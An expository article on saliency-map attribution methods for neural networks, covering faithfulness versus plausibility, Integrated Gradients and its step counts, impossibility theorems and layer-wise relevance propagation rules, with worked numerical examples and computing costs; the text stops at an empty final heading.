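# Faithfulness and computing cost of attribution methods: testing saliency maps by measurement

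## What attribution methods compute and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word) a score for its contribution to that output. Colouring each part of the input by its score produces a saliency map, or heatmap. Researchers apply these methods to image classifiers, image generators and large language models. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that range from debugging models to relating the structure of molecules to their chemical activity. The survey also raises a concern common to all these uses, which is whether the scores reflect what the model actually used, a property researchers call faithfulness.

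An image classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and the saliency map highlights the dog's head. The map is right only if the network's output for "dog" depends substantially on the pixels of the head and very little on the grass, the collar and everything else the map leaves dark. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, uses the same standard, under which a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Looking at the map can't confirm either condition, so someone has to test the network, for instance by covering the head and running the network again, and has to decide what to cover the head with.

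Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, took 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, used software to outline parts such as eyes and ears, and averaged the saliency scores in each part for an older image classifier, VGG16. The eyes scored highest, closely followed by the rest of the face. Relying on the face would be a sensible way to recognise a Chihuahua, but this result describes the maps and not necessarily how the classifier works. Six attribution methods produced largely similar rankings, but Hinns and Martens warn that even this similarity can mislead, because the ranking depends heavily on which parts the outlining software detects.

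### Scores, gradients and passes

In mathematical terms an attribution method is a function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies these methods by their mathematics, write it as

$$\Phi(f, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with $d$ features, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one.

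The function $f$ has to return a single number, and a classifier returns one number per class, so the user must first pick a class. The raw score that the network computes for a class is its logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, whereas Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, explain the probability. The probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit of "wolf" falls, and a map for the probability will then credit pixels that have no effect on the "dog" logit.

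A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. If a pixel's gradient is 3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. One backward pass computes the gradient for all 50,176 pixels. Changing the pixels one at a time would take 50,176 extra forward passes to get roughly the same values. Passes are a better unit of computation here than seconds, which depend on the hardware and the size of the network.

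### Three families of methods

Schinagl and colleagues group attribution methods by where the scores come from. Gradient and propagation methods compute them from the network's internals. The simplest uses the gradient itself as the map, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Integrated Gradients averages many gradients along a path from an "empty" reference input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the derivative with rules that distribute the output score layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. These methods are fast. Schinagl and colleagues measured 0.014 seconds per map for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, and 0.251 seconds for Integrated Gradients when explaining a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) on one graphics card. However, many of the rules fit only certain architectures, and local gradients can favour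 edges and textures over the features that determined the decision.

Removal methods, also called perturbation methods, change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, one of the oldest, slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. The most thorough version is the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages a feature's effect over every possible subset of the other features. This takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is more than a million at 20 features, so in practice people estimate it by sampling. Removal methods need only the network's outputs, and they have the advantage over a gradient of measuring the effect of a change directly. However, they need many forward passes. One method in the same comparison, which searches for the best order in which to remove patches, took 13.6 seconds per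 image. They also require choosing something to replace the removed part of the input. A photograph with a black square in it is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may not mean what it usually does.

An amortised explainer is a network trained once to predict attributions for another network, the target model. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trained one to estimate Shapley values in a single forward pass. On tabular data such as census records, sampling methods needed between 200 and 2,000 model evaluations to reach the same accuracy. The explainer that Schinagl and colleagues built for images takes 0.016 seconds, about as long as Grad-CAM. Because each new target model needs a new explainer, this approach saves computation only when there are many inputs to explain. Training the explainer also requires data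 similar to the target model's, and its predictions could be wrong.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most later work on evaluation relies on this distinction. They observed that many papers had confused the two and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds.

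*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where maps had one of these two properties without the other. An image classifier of a kind that predates deep networks recognised horses with state-of-the-art accuracy. On some horse pictures, layer-wise relevance propagation produced maps that highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. That corner held a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" decision weakened significantly. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output switched from "car" to "horse". The maps had highlighted something the classifier relied on, although a person shown only the map would conclude that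 the attribution method had failed. The researchers also tested a deep network trained for the same task, whose maps highlighted horse and rider, and cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged.

Cutting and pasting the tag showed that the odd-looking map was the faithful one. Anyone who had thought of the tag could have run this test without a map, but the map was what made people think of it. The result supports trusting these maps of this classifier, but not trusting the method everywhere.

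Image classifiers often react to watermark text. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) stamped random watermarks on images and tested 20 widely used networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Nearly all had output classes that reacted strongly to Chinese characters, including "broom" and "apron". In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes did. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that misleading watermark text also significantly lowers the accuracy of classifiers built on the more recent models CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, for selected pairs of class and watermark. Those classifiers were deliberately trained on watermarked images to make them more sensitive, so the result shows that they can learn to rely on watermarks but is little evidence of how often they do.

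A controlled experiment by Hinns and Martens shows why a faithful map is useful. They added watermarks to varying shares of the zebra pictures in a horse-or-zebra dataset and trained a network on each mixture. Once 15% of the zebra pictures carried a watermark, the saliency scores clearly showed its influence. Accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Between those shares, someone checking only accuracy would have noticed little, and discarding the maps because they looked wrong would have meant losing the evidence of the watermark's influence.

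Conversely, an explanation can help its users and still be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because they could trust the answer whenever the map looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

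### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the correct attribution for a trained network, so an attribution cannot be graded by comparing it with the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the important regions doesn't help either, since they mark what the model *should* have used. Researchers do score maps by their overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object, a test the source-tag map would fail badly, but Sarpong and Commey object that such scores conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

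Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, that many studies still work on the principle of "You'll know it when you see it". They use two heatmaps for a picture of a bird to show that looking at a heatmap isn't enough to tell whether the method or the model is flawed. A strange heatmap may come from a sound method applied to a flawed model, or from a flawed method applied to a sound model. A sensible heatmap can also mislead, because a flawed method can produce one for a flawed model.

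Even if a network were completely transparent, its attribution scores could still depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, a model that multiplies two features: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1. Measured from the reference input $(0, 0)$, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. Measured from $(1, 0)$, only the second feature has changed, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different reference input.

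Deng and colleagues show that nine popular methods produce markedly different saliency maps for the same bird picture, and infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful. They state that this inference assumes only one faithful attribution exists. The multiplication example shows that the assumption is false unless everyone first agrees on a reference input. Faithful methods can therefore disagree because they compute different quantities, but this doesn't excuse every disagreement, since a map that would be the same for a different network gives no information about the one being explained.

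Without an answer key, researchers measure consequences that a faithful attribution ought to have. A heatmap amounts to a claim about which parts of the input matter more, and one can test a claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Sarpong and Commey likewise find that the field has turned the word into several measures that are not equivalent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies three of them:

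- Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict, when the input changes, with the change that actually occurs. Low is good.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the highest-scored features. High is good.
- Sufficiency is the drop in output after keeping only the highest-scored features. Low is good.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, so whether an attribution counts as faithful can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. An attribution that picks out only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that word alone keeps the rating positive. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the rating stays positive when "superb" is deleted and "moving" remains. If the model instead requires both words, the same attribution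 gets the worst sufficiency score and a perfect comprehensiveness score, because the review loses its positive rating whether "superb" is the only word kept or the only word deleted.

Deletion and insertion curves are further variants that track the model's output as features are removed or added one after another. Dembinsky and colleagues counted 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The count covers all types of explanation and includes qualities besides faithfulness, such as brevity and stability. According to their table, the review covers literature up to January 2025, so it leaves out the most recent work.

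Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two differ. Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, they proposed measuring the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. We can then ask what the resulting number guarantees and how many passes through the model it takes to compute.

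In the multiplication example, the scores (½, ½) and (0, 1) each add up exactly to the output at the input minus the output at the reference input. This property, called completeness, is among the strongest guarantees available, but it doesn't determine how the total is split between the features. Testing a map can also take far more computation than producing it. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, while testing it with a deletion curve that removes a 224-by-224 photograph's pixels one at a time takes 50,176 forward passes.

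## Integrated Gradients and the number of gradients it needs

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be zero for a feature that determined the whole output. Consider a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. As $x$ goes from the reference input 0 to the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused the rise. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and a gradient map assigns $x$ an attribution of 0.

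Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue for a method they called Integrated Gradients. They had given up on evaluating attribution methods by experiment because they could think of no test that would distinguish a flawed method from a flawed model or an unnatural input. Instead, they wrote down axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have, and designed a method to satisfy them.

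### The formula and its axioms

The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad z(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x'),$$

where $F$ is the model, $\partial_i F$ its gradient for feature $i$, $x$ the input and $x'$ the reference input. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $z(\alpha)$ moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one. For a photograph and a black reference input, it is a picture that gradually brightens. The integral averages the feature's gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

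Completeness, the property that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, follows from the chain rule. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the line. Then

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient is undefined, but a kink that the line crosses at a single point does not change the integral.

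Completeness lets us treat the scores as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction, and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so those atoms did contribute identically. The strange scores reflected how the network worked, as with the source tag on the horse pictures.

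Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they are built.
- Completeness: the property just derived.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.
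- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference input, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the example shows. Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity, because when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

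Integrated gradients is nearly the only method that satisfies these axioms. Any curve from $x'$ to $x$ would also give complete scores, and each curve defines a different "path method". In 2004, Eric Friedman proved a theorem in economics about sharing a project's cost among its users. The theorem carries over to networks, where only path methods and averages of them always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among single paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) continues the search for sets of axioms that only one method can satisfy.

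### Counting the steps

A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With five steps in the ReLU example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$, compared with a true value of 1. With 51 steps, 25 points lie below the kink and the score is $2 \times 25/51$, or about 0.98.

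Adding a step doesn't always help. With 50 steps, one point lands exactly on the kink, where the usual software returns a ReLU gradient of 0, and the score falls to 0.96. The score also depends on where the points sit in each interval, and the formula puts them at the right-hand end. Five steps with points at the left-hand end would give 1.2, and four steps with points in the middle would give exactly 1.

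The gap between 0.8 and 1 is an error that can be measured without knowing the correct attribution. For any network, one subtracts the model's output at the reference input from its output at the input and compares the result with the sum of the scores. The last point on the line is the input itself, so the check adds only one forward pass, at the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend running this check and adding steps if the totals differ. They usually got the totals to within 5% of each other with 20 to 300 steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear.

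Errors in different features can cancel, however. Subtract one copy of the example function from another:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = [1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)] - [1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2)].$$

The output is 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the correct scores are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. These add up to 0, so the check passes even though both scores are 20% too small in magnitude. A photograph has 50,176 scores but only one total, so errors can cancel in many ways. Recomputing the map with twice as many steps and comparing the two maps is a stricter test, but it triples the total number of gradients.

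Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Two 2026 papers that compare path methods both use 200 steps per image for most of the methods. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so a graphics card can process many at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

Some users average the scores over several reference inputs, which multiplies the number of gradients, so 10 reference inputs at 200 steps each take 2,000. Averaging over noisy copies of the input also multiplies the number. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, combined path methods with this kind of averaging and stayed within a budget of 200 passes by using 10 noisy copies and only 20 steps for each. Testing how stable the maps are takes far more computation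 than making them. They calculate that a test with 100 images, 50 small disturbances of each and 200 steps takes a million forward and backward passes.

### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input for which the model's output is close to zero. The scores then divide up the output itself, and a reader can ignore the reference input when interpreting them. The researchers add that the reference input should also contain no signal. Tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope can push its score for "elephant" to zero, but a map measured from that picture could carry traces of it. Black images and images of pure noise both meet the requirement. They preferred black because it may give cleaner maps of edges. For text they used a vector of zeros in place of each word. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant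 words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit.

With a black reference input, any pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero, however the network uses it, because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero. The fur of a black cat therefore scores zero even if the network recognises the cat by it. A white reference input causes the same problem for white pixels.

Myana and colleagues tried twelve reference inputs with their own variant of the method on two networks. Uniform colours gave results close to those for black. Normally distributed noise cut the overlap between the map and the object by about three quarters for one network and hardly changed it for the other. The similarity between uniform colours and black may not carry over to Integrated Gradients, because the variant drops the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, which gives black pixels zero attribution when the reference is black.

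### What the variants buy

Most variants try to reduce the speckle in the maps, which comes from gradients that fluctuate wildly along the line. Myana and colleagues timed five path methods on 1,000 photographs with the same network and graphics card:

| Method | What it changes | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | – | 1.586 |
| IDGI | weights features by their squared gradients | 1.894 |
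| Entropy-regularised version | smooths those weights | 1.983 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | starts from a blurred image and sharpens it | 9.372 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | steers around large gradients | 31.682 |

At 200 steps, this comes to about 0.32 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 0.40 seconds for the entropy-regularised version. Guided Integrated Gradients takes 20 times as long per step, a difference that counting passes alone would not show. Each point on its path depends on the gradient at the previous point, so the graphics card cannot process the points together.

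The entropy-regularised version divides the change in output at each step among the features. Feature $i$ with gradient $g_i$ gets the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$, usually 3, controls how evenly the shares are spread. For 25% more time per step, the maps became far more stable. Small disturbances of the input changed them about 47 times less, on average, than they changed the maps of the next-best method, while scores on removal tests stayed level with the strongest rival.

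This version weakens the method's guarantees more than it increases computing time. The shares at each step add up to 1, and the changes in output from step to step add up to the total change, so the attributions have the right total even with a single step. Checking completeness therefore can't show whether too few steps were used. The formula also breaks the dummy axiom, because an exponential is never zero. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, whose gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, the default $\tau = 3$ gives 58% of the credit to $x_1$ and 42% to $x_2$, which the model ignores. The order of the two features is still right, and the removal tests in the paper depend only on the order. But part of the stability may come from spreading credit more evenly, and Myana and colleagues caution that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

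*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) changes only the path used by Integrated Gradients. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and the reference input into simple patterns ordered by size. It then adds the large patterns, which mostly carry the overall structure, before the small ones, which carry texture and noise. With 200 steps, it took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for Integrated Gradients, and scored clearly better on removal tests. Since it is a path method, its scores are still complete and unused features still get zero. It loses the symmetry between individual pixels, which only the straight line provides. Kim and colleagues prove the weaker property that the map rotates or flips with the image if rotating the image by 90 degrees or mirroring it never changes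 the model's output. The benefit seems specific to images. In a small trial on text, the spectral version came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only with a setting that made the two paths similar.

IG2, which Zhuo and Ge published in 2024, builds its path along steeper gradients to avoid flat regions, where gradients are uninformative. It scored below the spectral version in all nine combinations of dataset and network that Kim and colleagues compared, but they developed the spectral version themselves.

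### What a correct total leaves open

Two complete methods can divide the total differently even when they use the same reference input. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, rises from 0 to 1 between the reference input $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it attributes the whole increase to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. In each order, the output rises only when the second feature is switched on, so each feature receives ½ on average. Both attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

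Stricter principles rule out some methods but still leave several to choose from. Deng and colleagues describe an analysis that breaks a network's output into effects of single features and joint effects of several. It requires a method to count every effect, assign each one only to the features involved, and leave nothing unassigned. Six of fourteen methods passed, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, although these two divide the minimum differently. Deng and colleagues conclude that such principles can show that a method is unfaithful but can't confirm that it is faithful. Similarly, Kim and colleagues point out that the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients is not derived from any guarantee of faithfulness.

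### The impossibility theorems

People often use a feature's score to predict what would happen if that feature changed. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proved that complete and linear methods cannot answer such questions reliably without further assumptions about the model. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

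The ReLU example shows why. Consider three models with one input:

- $f(x) = x/2$, which is rising at $x = 2$;
- $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat there;
- $f(x) = x$ up to 1.5 and $3 - x$ beyond, which is falling there.

All three output 0 at the reference input and 1 at $x = 2$. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its score to be 1 in every case. Someone who knows only the score cannot tell whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

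The general theorem concerns a feature's effect when its value changes by at most $\delta$. It assumes that the reference input's value for that feature lies outside this range, as a black image's does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any number $\phi$, the class contains a model that behaves in exactly that way and whose score for the feature is $\phi$.

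It follows that no rule for turning scores into yes-or-no answers can beat random guessing in the worst case. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity the chance of answering no when the truth is no, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing by coin toss reaches this limit, with ½ for each. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Their example of the second mistake is a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a treatment's estimated benefit.

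The plain gradient does better on this kind of question if the changes are small enough. Its value of 0 at $x = 2$, which looked like a failure at the start of this section, is correct because a slight change in $x$ would not change the output. The Integrated Gradients score of 1 correctly measures how much the output has changed from its value at the reference input, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

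A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attribution methods also fail on the networks people actually train. If the model is linear, for instance, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied typical cases too. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they proved that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the reference input. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used the scores to predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients, with 20 steps and two different reference inputs, performed close to random guessing in almost every test, as did SHAP. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but were no better than chance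 on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weak evidence about whole regions such as a source tag.

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way out, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and that the question is whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ can ever change the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. Trying $n$ random values of the feature never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

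$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five forward passes detect an effect 92% of the time. This takes far less computation than a map with 200 steps, but it covers only one feature. The number of passes grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 passes for a detection rate above 90%. The theorems therefore allow reliable answers to narrow questions, but beyond a few pixels the guaranteed method quickly comes to need more computation than the map it replaces.

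Extra queries do not solve another problem, which arises when several models fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If a hospital's data contain two nearly interchangeable measurements, one network may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate network mostly on the second. A ranking that puts the measurements in the same order for both networks must be wrong about one of the networks.

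## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its choice of rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the network's units, one layer at a time, until every pixel or word has a share. It uses no reference input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. LRP takes roughly as much computation as a few gradients, while Integrated Gradients often takes hundreds. But the user has to choose a rule for how each layer divides the score, and that choice can determine whether a feature appears to support the output, oppose it or play no part.

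### From the output down to the input

The software first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the value of every unit. It then sets the relevance of the chosen class's output unit to that unit's score and the relevance of all other output units to zero. Next, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its value. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares from each. The software repeats this step layer by layer down to the input, where the relevances are the attribution scores.

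The total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)},$$

where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$. This property is conservation. It resembles completeness, but what it divides is the whole output and not the difference from the output at a reference input. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints of this kind instead of by one formula, and they pointed out that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique division nor a meaningful one.

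### The rules and a small example

Let $x_i$ be the value of a unit, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has already received. The product $x_i w_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to $j$. The basic rule shares out relevance in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

If a unit also has a bias, a constant added to its sum, the bias counts as one more contribution and keeps its share of the relevance.

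The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 1 and −0.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the two inputs get scores of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right)}\, R_j.$$

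With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scores shrink to about 9.1 and −9. They add up to only 0.09, so the stabiliser has absorbed most of the relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists the epsilon rule among the few that do not conserve total relevance.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions by enlarging the positive weights. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j.$$

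As $\gamma$ grows, this approaches the positive-weights rule, which ignores negative weights altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j.$$

The alpha-beta rule computes shares of the positive and negative contributions separately, multiplies them by $\alpha$ and $-\beta$ respectively, and conserves total relevance if $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

Now take a single unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The contributions are 4 and −1, and the output is 3. The rules divide it as follows:

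| Rule | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon, with a large $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| Positive weights | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Shares by absolute size | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

The last row applies a rule that Bach and colleagues made up as a warning. It conserves relevance exactly, but it gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against a class. Someone who checks only the totals can't tell this rule from the basic one, or tell whether $b$ counted against the output.

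We can test this by setting each input to 0 in turn. Setting $b$ to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4, so $b$ contributed −1. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, so $a$ contributed 3. The basic rule matches this test for $b$, and the positive-weights rule matches it for $a$. No conserving rule can match both, because its scores must add up to the output, 3, and these two values add up to 2.

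### When the basic rule is only a gradient

In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the basic rule gives each feature its gradient multiplied by its value. To see why, suppose that this already holds for the units of one layer, so $R_j = x_j\, \partial f/\partial x_j$. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged, so the denominator in the basic rule equals $x_j$ and cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j}\, x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

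The last step is the chain rule, summed over active units. Inactive units have no relevance and pass on no gradient, so leaving them out doesn't change the sum. The same argument applies to the next layer down. In the example, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, and multiplying it elementwise by the input $(2, 1)$ gives 4 and −1.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved this for the epsilon rule when $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion in a different way and found identical maps in an experiment.

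The basic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the gradient. For the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, which motivated Integrated Gradients, it gives the only feature, $x$, a score of 0 and assigns the whole output of 1 to a bias, so conservation holds only if the bias is counted. On a ReLU network, the basic rule also produces the same scores as gradient times input, so it cannot be more faithful. If a study of such a network reports that LRP did better, the advantage must come from a different rule or a sizeable $\varepsilon$.

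With other nonlinearities the two methods give different results, and LRP's are not always better. Ancona and colleagues showed that the epsilon rule is equivalent to backpropagation with each nonlinearity's derivative $f'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero, this ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, while the derivative is about 0.25. They found that relevance then concentrated on a few features and the maps became meaningless.

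### Choosing a rule for each layer

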